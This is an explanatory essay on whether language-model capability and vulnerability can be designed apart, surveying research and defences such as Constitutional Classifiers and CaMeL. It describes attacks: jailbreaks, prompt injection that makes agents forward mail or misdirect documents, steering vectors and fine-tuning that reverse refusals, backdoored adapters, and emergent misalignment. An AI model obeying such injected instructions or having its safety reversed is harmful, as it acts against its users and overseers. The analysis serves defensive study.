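# Whether capability and vulnerability in AI models can be designed apart

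## What capability, vulnerability and attack surface mean in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets by training. In the longest stage, pretraining, the program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of the weights. The resulting model can write code and explain chemistry, but few people would want to use it as it stands. Developers therefore train it further until it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. They also add filters, attach small modules that specialise it, and connect it to mailboxes, databases and other software.

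Each of these additions gives the model or the system around it something it lacked, but also gives attackers something new to target. A model that follows instructions may also follow an attacker's instructions, a filter is another program that an attacker can try to fool, and a module downloaded from the internet may contain something its description leaves out. Researchers disagree about whether this link is unavoidable or only a result of how developers build such systems today. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the same words to mean different things.

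### Capability, vulnerability and coupling

A capability is something a model or system can do that it could not do before a given change. Solving olympiad problems in mathematics is one. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is another, although everyday usage would file that under safety and treat it as the opposite. The word "system" matters here as well: a filter leaves the model's weights alone, yet a chatbot with a filter can block an answer that the bare model would have given. (Security writers also speak of an attacker's capabilities, by which they mean what the attacker has access to. "Access" is the less confusing word.)

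A vulnerability is a property that lets an attacker make the system behave against the intent of its owner or user. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, also include weaknesses that can be triggered by accident. Accidents matter because they can make a model easier to attack. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, and found in their own tests that entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training.

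The *attack surface* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. For a language model, that means all the inputs, weights and components through which an attacker can affect the system. A vulnerability is a point on that surface where an attack can succeed. For example, a new tool that passes the model only today's date adds to the attack surface but probably adds no significant vulnerability.

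Coupling occurs when a change that adds a capability also adds a vulnerability that depends on it. The clearest example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The agency compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a form. Prompt injection depends on the model's ability to follow instructions, so a model without that ability would be immune to the attack, but it would also be of little use.

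A capability and a vulnerability can also arrive together without either depending on the other. Suppose someone downloads a module that improves a model's legal drafting, but its maker has planted a secret phrase in it that makes the model misbehave. This isn't evidence of coupling, because an honest maker could have supplied the drafting skill alone. Coupling exists only if removing the vulnerability reduces the capability. Decoupling is a design that keeps the capability while removing the matching vulnerability or putting it out of the attacker's reach.

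### Four threat models

Whether a system is safe depends on who is attacking it and what access they have. A threat model specifies what the attacker can see and change. Four threat models cover most of the research on language models.

| The attacker | What the attacker can change | Typical attack | Term in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes the prompt | their own messages to the model | jailbreak: wording that gets a model to break its safety rules | query access |
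| writes data the model reads | web pages, e-mails, documents | prompt injection | resource control |
| holds the weights | the model's parameters | further training that removes refusals | model control |
| supplies a component | a module, dataset or tool that someone else installs | backdoor: a hidden trigger for bad behaviour | supply-chain attack; training data control |

Natanzi and Tang divide attackers more finely, into seven kinds, including the insider with privileged access to logs and settings. They also count commands that the user types directly as "prompt injection", and call the injection "indirect" when the commands are hidden in outside content. The categories also overlap. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without seeing its weights, which gives an outsider some of the power of someone who holds the weights. An attacker can also move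 from one category to another. Natanzi and Tang describe one who starts as an ordinary user, poisons a public web page, waits until a model retrieves it, and uses what the model then does to gain more access.

A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers shows how much the choice of row matters. The model has had refusal training, and a filter checks prompts and answers for chemical-weapons content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The system refused over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts held back from training when the filters were on, compared with 14% when they were off. This design is strong against people who can only type prompts.

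If the company then publishes the weights, the design stays the same, but anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filter, which is a separate program. The refusal training is included in the weights, but further training can remove it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, about these risks in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed. They add that a release is irreversible.

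Suppose instead that the company keeps the weights and connects the chatbot to its customers' mail. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent, a model that acts through software tools, if the agent is allowed to write to a database. A filter trained on chemical weapons would let through a line in an incoming e-mail asking for last month's invoices to go to a new address. That request is dangerous only because of who wrote it. A module with a hidden trigger would also pass every test that doesn't happen to use the trigger. A claim that a model is safe therefore needs to specify the attacker.

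### What developers add, and where it sits

Alignment training comes after pretraining and makes a model follow instructions, prefer approved behaviour and refuse harmful requests. NIST describes the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. In the last stage, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

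This procedure does not aim to delete what the model learned in pretraining. The weights that encode knowledge of chemistry now also encode a tendency to refuse certain questions about it, and NIST notes that attackers can later target the training to bring harmful capabilities back. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an older survey, cites work in which direct preference optimisation, a simpler relative of RLHF, deactivated what the model had learned without changing it, and an attacker could easily reactivate it.

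To understand what "deactivated" could mean, one needs to know about activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, activations change with every token. Each layer represents a token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the list, and some directions correspond to things that people have words for. A common way to find one is to average the activations over many texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. When the texts are requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, the result approximates the refusal direction, along which refusing and complying differ most.

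A steering vector is a fixed vector of this kind that someone adds to the activations while the model runs. If h is the list of activations, v the vector and α its strength, the model continues from h + αv instead of h. This shifts its behaviour, for example by making it more formal or more inclined to refuse. Subtracting the vector shifts the behaviour the other way. Someone who holds the weights can do this in a few lines of code, but someone who can only type prompts cannot add the vector directly.

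A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs, outputs or activations and blocks what it judges harmful. Sharma and colleagues placed one classifier in front of the model, to read the prompt, and one behind it. The one behind scores the answer token by token, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as the score crosses a threshold. Both classifiers are themselves language models, fine-tuned for this one job. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later system from Anthropic, brought part of the filter inside. Its first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations and squeezes it into a probability:

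p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe measures activations along a direction, while a steering vector shifts them along one. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. The system passes only suspicious exchanges on to a check that takes more compute.

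The small modules mentioned at the start are adapters, and most of them use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of big tables of weights, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of such a matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a correction in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

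W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added, but the correction can act along at most r independent directions. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapter at first leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, B and A have 262,144 entries together, one sixty-fourth as many. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the general count for rank r as r(d_in + d_out), compared with d_in × d_out for the full matrix, where d_in and d_out are the layer's input and output sizes. It also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, as many implementations do. When Hu and colleagues used rank 4 for some of the matrices in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the file for one customised version shrank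 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

People can therefore post adapters online, download them and swap them like plug-ins. A user can merge an adapter into the base model, subtract BA to get the original back, and add another. Using several at once, as in W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, is called composition, and adapters that behave well alone are not guaranteed to behave well together. An adapter with a small file can still have a large effect, because the model uses its correction when processing every token.

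### Attack success and false positives

Most experiments on these defences report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour it aims at. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a filter or model wrongly treats as harmful. Neither rate means much alone, because a filter can bring the first to zero by blocking every request and the second to zero by blocking none.

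Sharma and colleagues' first prototype held up well through an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attacks by people competing for rewards, but it refused far more requests than later versions did. Their improved system let through fewer than 5 in 100 test attacks, compared with 86 in 100 for the unfiltered model. It also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newer system flags 0.05% of real traffic. Over a million exchanges, that is 500 flagged, compared with 3,800 additional refusals under the earlier system.

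Some of those refusals will have been correct, so the figures are only an upper bound on false positives in real traffic. An average can also hide how much more the refusals affect some users than others. If, for illustration, one exchange in a hundred concerned chemistry and all the extra refusals fell there, then refusals amounting to 0.38% of all traffic would be 38% of the chemists' traffic. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but a filter for chemical weapons will make its mistakes among people who ask about chemicals, so a fair test has to include their questions.

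The same attack can succeed or fail depending on what counts as a success. In the test of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues set attackers ten forbidden questions. No one got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count. When it needed similar detail, no one got more than six. The success rate per attempt also understates the risk from someone who can keep trying. If an attack has a 1% chance of working each time and the attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

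Both figures matter for models without a filter too. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" for changes in a model's safety behaviour after further training, which can make it answer more harmful requests or refuse more innocent ones. If a developer reports only that fewer jailbreaks work on a newly trained model, the model may be safer, or it may just refuse more requests of every kind.

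### Three meanings of "designed apart"

The claim that developers can design capability and vulnerability apart can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

Capability and vulnerability can be separate in outcome, meaning that capability rises and attack success does not. Checking this requires measuring both before and after a change, along with false positives. These measurements don't explain why the result holds, and its reliability depends on the quality of the attacks tested. A cleverer attack can later overturn it even if the model hasn't changed.

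One way to separate capability from safety is to put them in different parts of the system. A separate filter is the clearest example, because a developer can retrain it without changing the model. Developers can test for this separation by removing a part and checking what else is lost. But the separation also helps anyone who has the model's weights, since they can leave out the part that refuses requests and keep the part that does chemistry, so even a perfectly modular system can be easy to attack.

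Capability and vulnerability can also be separated by limiting access, so that the vulnerability remains but an attacker cannot reach it. An assistant that can read e-mail but not send it may still fall for a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, but no mail will leave. Similarly, further training would remove a model's refusals, but outsiders cannot do that training if the weights stay on a guarded server. Limiting access is ordinary security practice and often the easiest remedy, but it works only as long as the barrier holds. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

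Researchers fall roughly into three camps on the link between capability and vulnerability. The first holds that the link is inherent, because the more precisely a model learns what it must not do, the easier it becomes to push it into doing it. This view is called the alignment paradox. The second camp attributes the link to current architectures, and expects that a system that keeps instructions, data and permissions separate can remain capable without the vulnerability. The third camp holds that protection added from outside will always be removed eventually, so safety has to be part of the model's own capability, learned together with its other abilities.

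## The view that every safety capability brings its own weakness

On this view, the link between capability and vulnerability is inherent because a model has to recognise danger to refuse a dangerous request, and whatever lets it recognise danger could also help someone who is looking for it. In *There and Back Again*, West and Aydin (2024) coined the term "alignment paradox" for the idea that the closer developers bring a model to their own values, the easier it becomes for someone else to turn the model against those values.

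### The alignment paradox

West and Aydin argue that nobody can learn what is good without also learning what is bad, and that developers often define good behaviour as the absence of bad behaviour, as the word "harmless" does. Alignment training therefore sharpens a model's distinction between the two. Once the model represents this distinction separately from subject, style and everything else it knows, an attacker can reverse it and leave the rest alone. The model would then write and reason as well as before but aim at the opposite of what its developers wanted. The same attack is less precise on a model with a vaguer distinction, because any push towards "bad" also changes other things.

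There is good evidence that models can recognise both aligned and misaligned behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered multiple-choice questions that included plainly misaligned options. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) described a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model chose misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. When the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose, it picked them 99% of the time. This ability isn't a weakness in itself. GPT-5.2 was only following the second prompt, much as a toxicologist can name poisons without wanting to poison anyone. Models also learn much about bad behaviour in pretraining, before any alignment training. The paradox therefore depends on a stronger claim, that alignment training makes the distinction between good and bad behaviour easier to reverse.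 West and Aydin sketch three ways an attacker might reverse it.

The most direct attack changes the model's internal activations. Suppose a question about a war could receive either a neutral answer or one that favours the aggressor. According to West and Aydin, the activations just before the slanted answer differ from those before the neutral one by roughly the same offset, whatever the question. Someone who holds the weights can add this offset, called a steering vector, to the activations to slant the answers. They argue that this works reliably in a well-aligned model, where the two groups of activations lie far apart, but often fails in a weakly aligned one, where the groups overlap. They illustrate this with a drawing and present no data. Researchers can test it in real models by measuring refusal directions.

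Most outsiders can't reach a model's activations, but they can write prompts, and a long or carefully written prompt may lead a model to adopt a persona with different values. West and Aydin recall a New York Times reporter's long conversation with the Bing chatbot in February 2023, during which the chatbot talked about hacking and destruction. They think developers face a dilemma, because training away the last traces of a bad persona means teaching the model an even sharper distinction between good and bad, which a prompt could then exploit.

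An attacker can also leave the model alone and use a separate language model to edit its answers, changing only the values they express. A government that can't train its own chatbot could pass questions to a foreign one and rewrite the replies. West and Aydin argue that the aligned model makes such an editor easier to build, because it is good at correcting slanted text and the editor can learn to do the reverse from examples of those corrections. Training the aligned model can't stop an editor that works outside it. West and Aydin don't discuss, however, that the attack fails when the model refuses to answer. An editor can change the slant of an answer, but it has nothing to work with if the model won't explain how to make a weapon.

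Neither version of West and Aydin's article reports an experiment. The revised version, published in Communications of the ACM as *The AI Alignment Paradox*, is labelled "Opinion" and is more cautious. West and Aydin changed "the easier we make it" to "the easier we may make it", except in a caption. The first version's abstract calls the problem inherent in all alignment endeavours, while the revised text places it in "today's mainstream AI alignment research" and encourages other researchers to formalise and investigate it. The narrower claim leaves open the possibility that a different design could avoid the problem.

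### How long a prompt has to be

For their claim about prompts, West and Aydin rely on a theorem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if a model retains any probability of behaving badly, then under certain assumptions some prompt will bring the bad behaviour out. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

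P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is a component that behaves badly, and P₊ is one that behaves well. The bad component's share before any prompt is α. This is like tossing a weighted coin to decide which of two authors writes the whole text. A reader who sees a few sentences typical of the bad author will suspect that author is writing and expect more of the same. Similarly, when the model reads a prompt that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one, its predictions shift toward the bad component.

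How fast they change depends on β, the distinguishability of the two components. Wolf and colleagues define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it measures how much evidence an average sentence from the bad component gives about its origin. Each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by a factor of about e^β. According to the theorem, a prompt of the following length, counted in sentences, is enough to turn the model:

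length = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The logarithms are natural. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is the gap the attacker will accept between the model's average score and the level that counts as bad.

If α is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the first term alone gives a length of log(100)/0.1, or about 46 sentences. The odds start at 99 to 1 against the bad component, and each sentence multiplies them by about 1.105 in its favour, so they are roughly even after 46. If better training cuts α a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the attacker's work only doubles, to 92 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of the bad component's share. If the same training also doubles β to 0.2, the length falls back to 46, which cancels the gain. The other two terms cover the sentences needed beyond even odds. With ε at 0.1, they bring the totals to about 83 sentences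 for the original model, 129 with only α reduced, and 64 with both changes. By this measure, the model with both changes is easier to turn than the original.

This makes the paradox precise. Alignment lowers α, which lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but it may also raise β, which shortens it. Considering only the first term, alignment makes the required prompt shorter only if β grows by a larger factor than log(1/α).

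Wolf and colleagues tried to measure these quantities in Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract a bad component from a real model, so they made a stand-in by fine-tuning a copy with LoRA to show the unwanted behaviour. They then gave the ordinary chat model increasingly long passages written by the stand-in. For one behaviour, related to agreeableness, they estimated the first term at about three sentences. That was close to the number needed in practice to make the model show the behaviour, although some of its answers still included attempts to avoid it. Across behaviours, they estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20, far from the round numbers above. A log(1/α) of 18 means a bad share of about 1 in 66 million, and even with the lowest β, the first term for that share is less than four sentences.

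The evidence that alignment raises β comes from comparing the chat model with its pretrained version. For both behaviours that Wolf and colleagues tested, the pretrained model's estimated β was a fifth of the chat model's. This hints that RLHF makes bad behaviour both rarer and more distinguishable. If β does rise fivefold, a bad share of one in a hundred would have to fall to one in ten billion to keep the first term unchanged.

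Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture. Their theorem proves that a model with some remaining tendency to behave badly can be prompted into doing so, but it doesn't prove that alignment raises β. They also write that a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt, though a rise in β might complicate this, and that pretrained models are easy to provoke. West and Aydin therefore overstated their case when they first described their dilemma as "demonstrated both theoretically and empirically". Their revised article claims only evidence, which consists of estimates from stand-ins for two behaviours in a model family that is now three years old.

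The same mathematics implies that a model becomes more resistant when the developer puts a protective system prompt before the user's text, because the length that the theorem guarantees grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. Each protective sentence adds an estimated 1.5 to 3 sentences, roughly, to the bound for Llama 2. In the experiment, the default protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. The model's own refusals have a similar effect in a conversation, because each refusal becomes part of the text the model reads next and counts as evidence for the good component. An attacker whose short, blunt opening request is refused therefore faces a harder task in the rest of the conversation.

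The bound is a limited guide to real attacks. It gives a prompt length that is sufficient for an attack, but a shorter prompt may also work, and the shortest working prompt may not get shorter when the bound falls. The proof also assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt, and a model that slips and then corrects itself may contain no such component.

The theorem also covers a model with fixed weights, which is only one part of most deployed systems. Wolf and colleagues consider one addition, in which the developer samples n answers and releases the best-aligned one. This adds log(n)/β to the length, so choosing among 100 answers would add 46 sentences in the first example above. The theorem doesn't cover a separate filter that can withhold every answer, though another impossibility theorem applies to filters.

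### A toy model of inversion

A toy model, with numbers invented for illustration, can test the logic of West and Aydin's claim about internal states. Each internal state is a point on a line, where points above zero lead to safe behaviour and points below zero lead to unsafe behaviour. The safe and unsafe states are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Their means are +3 and −3 in a strongly aligned model, and +0.5 and −0.5 in a weakly aligned one. The attacker takes states from the safe group and shifts them downwards.

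| Shift | Strongly aligned model: share of the safe group below zero | Weakly aligned model: share of the safe group below zero |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1% | 31% |
| equal to the gap between the centres (6 or 1) | 99.9% | 69% |
| fixed at 3 | 50% | 99.4% |

A shift equal to each model's gap gives the result that West and Aydin describe, turning almost every state in the strong model and about 69% in the weak one. Even the 69% overstates the attack's effect, since 31% of the weak model's safe group was below zero before the shift. If the attacker can shift states by at most 3, a larger share turns in the weak model. No single shift applied to both models turns a larger share of the strong model's states. In this model, the paradox appears only if the attacker can make larger shifts when the gap is larger.

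In practice, damage to the rest of the model limits how far an attacker can steer it. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, steered a pretrained model towards better behaviour and an RLHF-trained model towards worse. In their analysis, the change in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the steering vector. The model's ability to answer other questions correctly falls with the square of the size, at least while the vector is small. If this rule held over the whole range, a behaviour shift of 6 would reduce that ability 36 times as much as a shift of 1. This loss may not matter to an attacker who only wants offensive text, but it would matter to one who wants competent help with dangerous chemistry.

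Some evidence suggests that stronger alignment is also harder to reverse from the outside. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) examines how far interventions can move a model's recommendations in decision-support scenarios. A Llama base model with no post-training favoured the option consistent with alignment in 10 of 20 scenarios, so it had no consistent preference to overcome. Among the commercial models, the interventions moved GPT past the point of indifference in 25% of the eligible conditions and Claude in 1.7%. In 59 of 60 conditions, Claude did not choose the other option in any of 50 draws. This fits the fixed-budget row of the table. However, the scenarios are about advice, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

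The toy model leaves out one thing that favours West and Aydin. On a line there is only one direction in which to push, whereas an attacker who works with real activations has to find the right one among thousands of dimensions. A common estimate is the difference between the average unsafe state and the average safe state, which random scatter blurs. Suppose that the states scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, that the gap between the centres is g, and that the attacker has n examples from each group. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation, is then roughly

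g / √(g² + 2d/n)

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples of each kind, this is about 0.90 for the strong model and 0.33 for the weak one. A wide gap makes the direction much easier to find, as the paradox requires. But with 100,000 examples of each kind, the weak model's figure rises to about 0.96, so an attacker with enough data can make up most of the difference.

### Two inversions that happened

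Flipping a sign can also reverse a distinction. If a program computes a score for how bad something is, whoever controls the program can change a minus sign to a plus, which takes the same effort however accurate the score is. In the toy model, flipping the sign of every state turns +3 into −3 and +0.5 into −0.5, which puts 99.9% of the strong model's safe group and 69% of the weak model's below zero. The gap-sized shift has the same effect on these groups, but it needs a budget that grows with the gap. Researchers have documented such inversions in two quite different settings.

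One was an accident at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes using RLHF to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model kept the text readable.

Then a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, Ziegler and colleagues explain, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Training therefore pushed the model toward the worst-rated text while still holding it close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers, who describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad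 output", were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

This fits West and Aydin's argument closely. The raters' low scores had trained the reward model to recognise explicit text, and the bug caused that text to be rewarded. With a less accurate reward model, the output would probably have been less consistently explicit. But the bug acted on the training process, which outsiders don't normally control, and anyone who did control it could have rewarded explicit text directly. The existing reward model would have saved them some labelling, but not much, since Ziegler and colleagues got good results on this task with only 5,000 human comparisons.

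In the other case, the inversion was deliberate and the knowledge was much harder to replace. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which Ekins published in 2022 with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues, describes a demonstration at his company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The company's software proposes new molecules as possible medicines, normally rewarding predicted activity against a disease and penalising predicted toxicity. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how such tools might be misused. To prepare, the team made the software reward toxicity. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

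The software only predicted that the molecules would be toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from a co-author's university, notes that the exercise produced no physical molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the demonstration established how easily someone can redirect such software but left open whether the particular molecules are toxic.

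The toxicity predictor is nevertheless a clear case of coupling in the strict sense. Software that can rank molecules from least to most toxic can also rank them in the reverse order. Nobody can remove one ranking and keep the other, and making the predictor more accurate improves both.

Developers can still limit access to such models. The team recommended offering them through an online interface and releasing code and data only on request. Ekins recalls that the journal's editor and reviewers cut details of the method even after the team had censored itself. With an interface, the capability and the weakness would remain linked, since a user who received toxicity scores could still use them to pick the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. But the owner could see who was requesting the scores and revoke their access.

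Someone who can only prompt a chatbot can't flip the sign. They have to work against the gap with text the model will accept, and for them the paradox depends on the conjecture about β. Someone who holds the weights may come closer to a reversal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave much more generally, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that this kind of training substantially raised the share of misaligned answers on its tests. This suggests that a few kinds of bad example can cause a broad change inside a model. The result would support the paradox only if the change also came more easily in better-aligned models.

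## The view that architecture can separate the two

People who hold this view agree that attackers can exploit what a model has learned, but they blame this on how developers currently build AI systems. One network reads everything, decides what to do and acts with whatever permissions its owner has given it. They argue that if software outside the network took over some of those jobs, the system could keep most of its abilities and lose the weaknesses that come with them.

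### A precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had a similar argument about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make a classifier choose the wrong category by changing each pixel too slightly for people to notice. Developers can train a classifier to resist such changes, but it then usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this loss is sometimes unavoidable, and proved it for an artificial case.

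Suppose every item belongs to class +1 or class −1. One strong feature matches the item's class 95% of the time, and small changes can't flip it. There are also d weak features, each scattered around +η in class +1 and −η in class −1 with a standard deviation of 1. When η is small, a single weak feature gives almost no information, but the average of all d has a standard deviation of 1/√d. If η is 3/√d, the average falls on the correct side of zero 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by 2η can move its centre from +η to −η, and the average then falls on the wrong side of zero 99.9% of the time.

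Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has an accuracy of at least 1 − δ on untouched items, this attacker can reduce its accuracy to at most δp/(1 − p) on altered ones, where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy on untouched items gets at most 19% right under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack. This is coupling in the strict sense, because the attacker reverses the weak features that supply the last few points of accuracy.

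Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real pictures are like this. They measured how close pictures from different classes come to each other, taking the largest difference at any pixel as the distance. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest pair differed by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks that researchers usually study on this collection change a pixel by at most 0.031, so an attacker could make two pictures identical only if they were within 0.062 of each other. If all pictures of these kinds are similarly separated, a classifier that labels each picture by the nearest genuine one could be both accurate and resistant to these attacks. The artificial example has no such gap, because its bell curves overlap.

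The reply showed that these image datasets don't force a trade-off against attacks of this size. It didn't show how to find the ideal classifier from a limited number of examples, and Yang and colleagues found that the training methods of the time fell well short of it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) still describes the problem as open after more than a decade of research. The result also doesn't carry over directly to language, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so separating safe from unsafe text requires something other than distance.

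### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection looks like the hardest case for this view because it exploits the ability to follow instructions. But the software around the model has information that the model lacks, such as which passage the user typed and which a mail server delivered. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the programmer who named the attack, traces the vulnerability to the moment when an application joins the two passages into a single stream of tokens. The model then has to infer from wording and context which parts to obey, and Willison knows of no reliable way to make it do this.

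*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that no language model of the usual kind can perfectly separate instructions from data. The proof covers transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, which turn instructions and data into points in the same space. Unless something enforces a separation between the two, according to the proof, some attack will always be possible.

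One impossibility proof applies only to systems without enforced separation, which is a feature of the design, so it does not show that the weakness is inherent. The same work compares these systems to ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in shared memory and needed protections in hardware, running software and programming languages to stop attackers from passing off one as the other. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection. Programmers learned to send a visitor's text through a separate channel, and databases can still run every command they could before.

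### How CaMeL handles an e-mail

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea to agents. It builds on Willison's proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) to divide an assistant between two language models.

One model, the planner, receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never the contents of e-mails, web pages or files. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. A second model, the reader, has no tools and extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and checks each call against security rules.

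Willison works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest e-mail and remind him of a meeting the next day. Put into words, the planner's program has three steps:

1. Fetch the latest e-mail and store it as *email*.
2. Have the reader find Bob's address in *email* and store it as *address*.
3. Send a reminder, whose wording the planner has already written, to *address*.

Suppose the e-mail also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model would read this instruction in the same stream as the user's request and might obey it. In CaMeL, the planner has finished its program before the reader opens the e-mail. The reader sees the instruction and may try to follow it, but it can't forward anything. It can only return a value for *address*, which must have the form of an e-mail address.

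The attacker can still try to make the reader return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original proposal did not prevent this. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that if the user had asked the assistant to send Bob a document, the document would go to the attacker even though every step of the plan stayed the same. CaMeL therefore attaches tags to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording where the value came from and who may read it. (Debenedetti and colleagues call them "capabilities", an older security term unrelated to what a model can do.) The interpreter treats *address* as untrusted because it came from *email*. The rule in this example allows the assistant to write only to recipients the user trusts, so the interpreter checks whether the address is on the user's list. If it is, the interpreter sends the reminder; otherwise, it can prompt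 the user for approval first.

The user will sometimes get that question even when the address really is Bob's. Someone also has to write and update the rules. Willison worries that people who are constantly asked for approval will start to approve everything.

### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add an action to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information fix every sequence of actions the system could take, and outside data can at most select among them. The guarantee holds even if the model reading the untrusted text obeys every planted instruction, so it doesn't depend on which attacks someone has tested. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks offers much weaker protection, because attackers will look for the remaining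 1%.

The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the actions. A poisoned e-mail can still make the reader produce a false summary, which the user may believe. It can also influence which planned branch the program takes. If the plan is to pay an invoice when the reader finds it correct and to query it otherwise, an attacker who deceives the reader can get the invoice paid unless a rule prevents it. CaMeL also treats the user's own request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants to misuse the system.

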